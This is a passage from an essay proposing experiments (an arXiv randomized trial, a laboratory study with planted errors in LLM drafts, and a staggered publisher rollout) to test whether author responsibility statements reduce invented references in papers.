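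Software would then look up the references in every paper, and people who didn't know which message the author had seen would examine the suspicious ones. arXiv should assign people rather than papers to the groups, and keep frequent co-authors in the same group, because an author who sees the statement may mention it to a colleague who doesn't. It would also have to show the message several days before submission. Otherwise the message could fail just because authors had no time to act on it.

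The experiment would need a lot of papers, because most contain no invented references. Suppose 1% of papers have at least one and the statement reduces this to 0.75%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, arXiv would need about 21,800 papers in each group, or 87,000 in total. Few journals publish that many in a decade, but arXiv receives that many in a little over two months. Keeping co-authors in the same group would raise the number somewhat.

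A laboratory experiment could measure directly how well people check an LLM's text, and it would need far fewer participants. Researchers would give each participant an LLM's draft on a subject they know, with several errors planted in it, such as an invented reference and a real one that doesn't support its sentence. Some participants would sign a responsibility statement before starting and others would not. A third group would be told that they would have to explain one randomly chosen claim to an expert afterwards. The researchers would then count how many planted errors each group found. If the third group did much better than those who only signed, journals would learn that questioning authors is worthwhile. However, participants would know they were being watched, so they may check more carefully than they would at home with a deadline the next day.

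Publishers could learn from changes they have already decided to make. De Bie reports that Springer plans to require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. A publisher could introduce such a rule in a random half of its journals first and in the rest six months later, and compare the two halves during those six months. The comparison would be informative only if the publisher kept its penalties and screening for false references the same in both halves.
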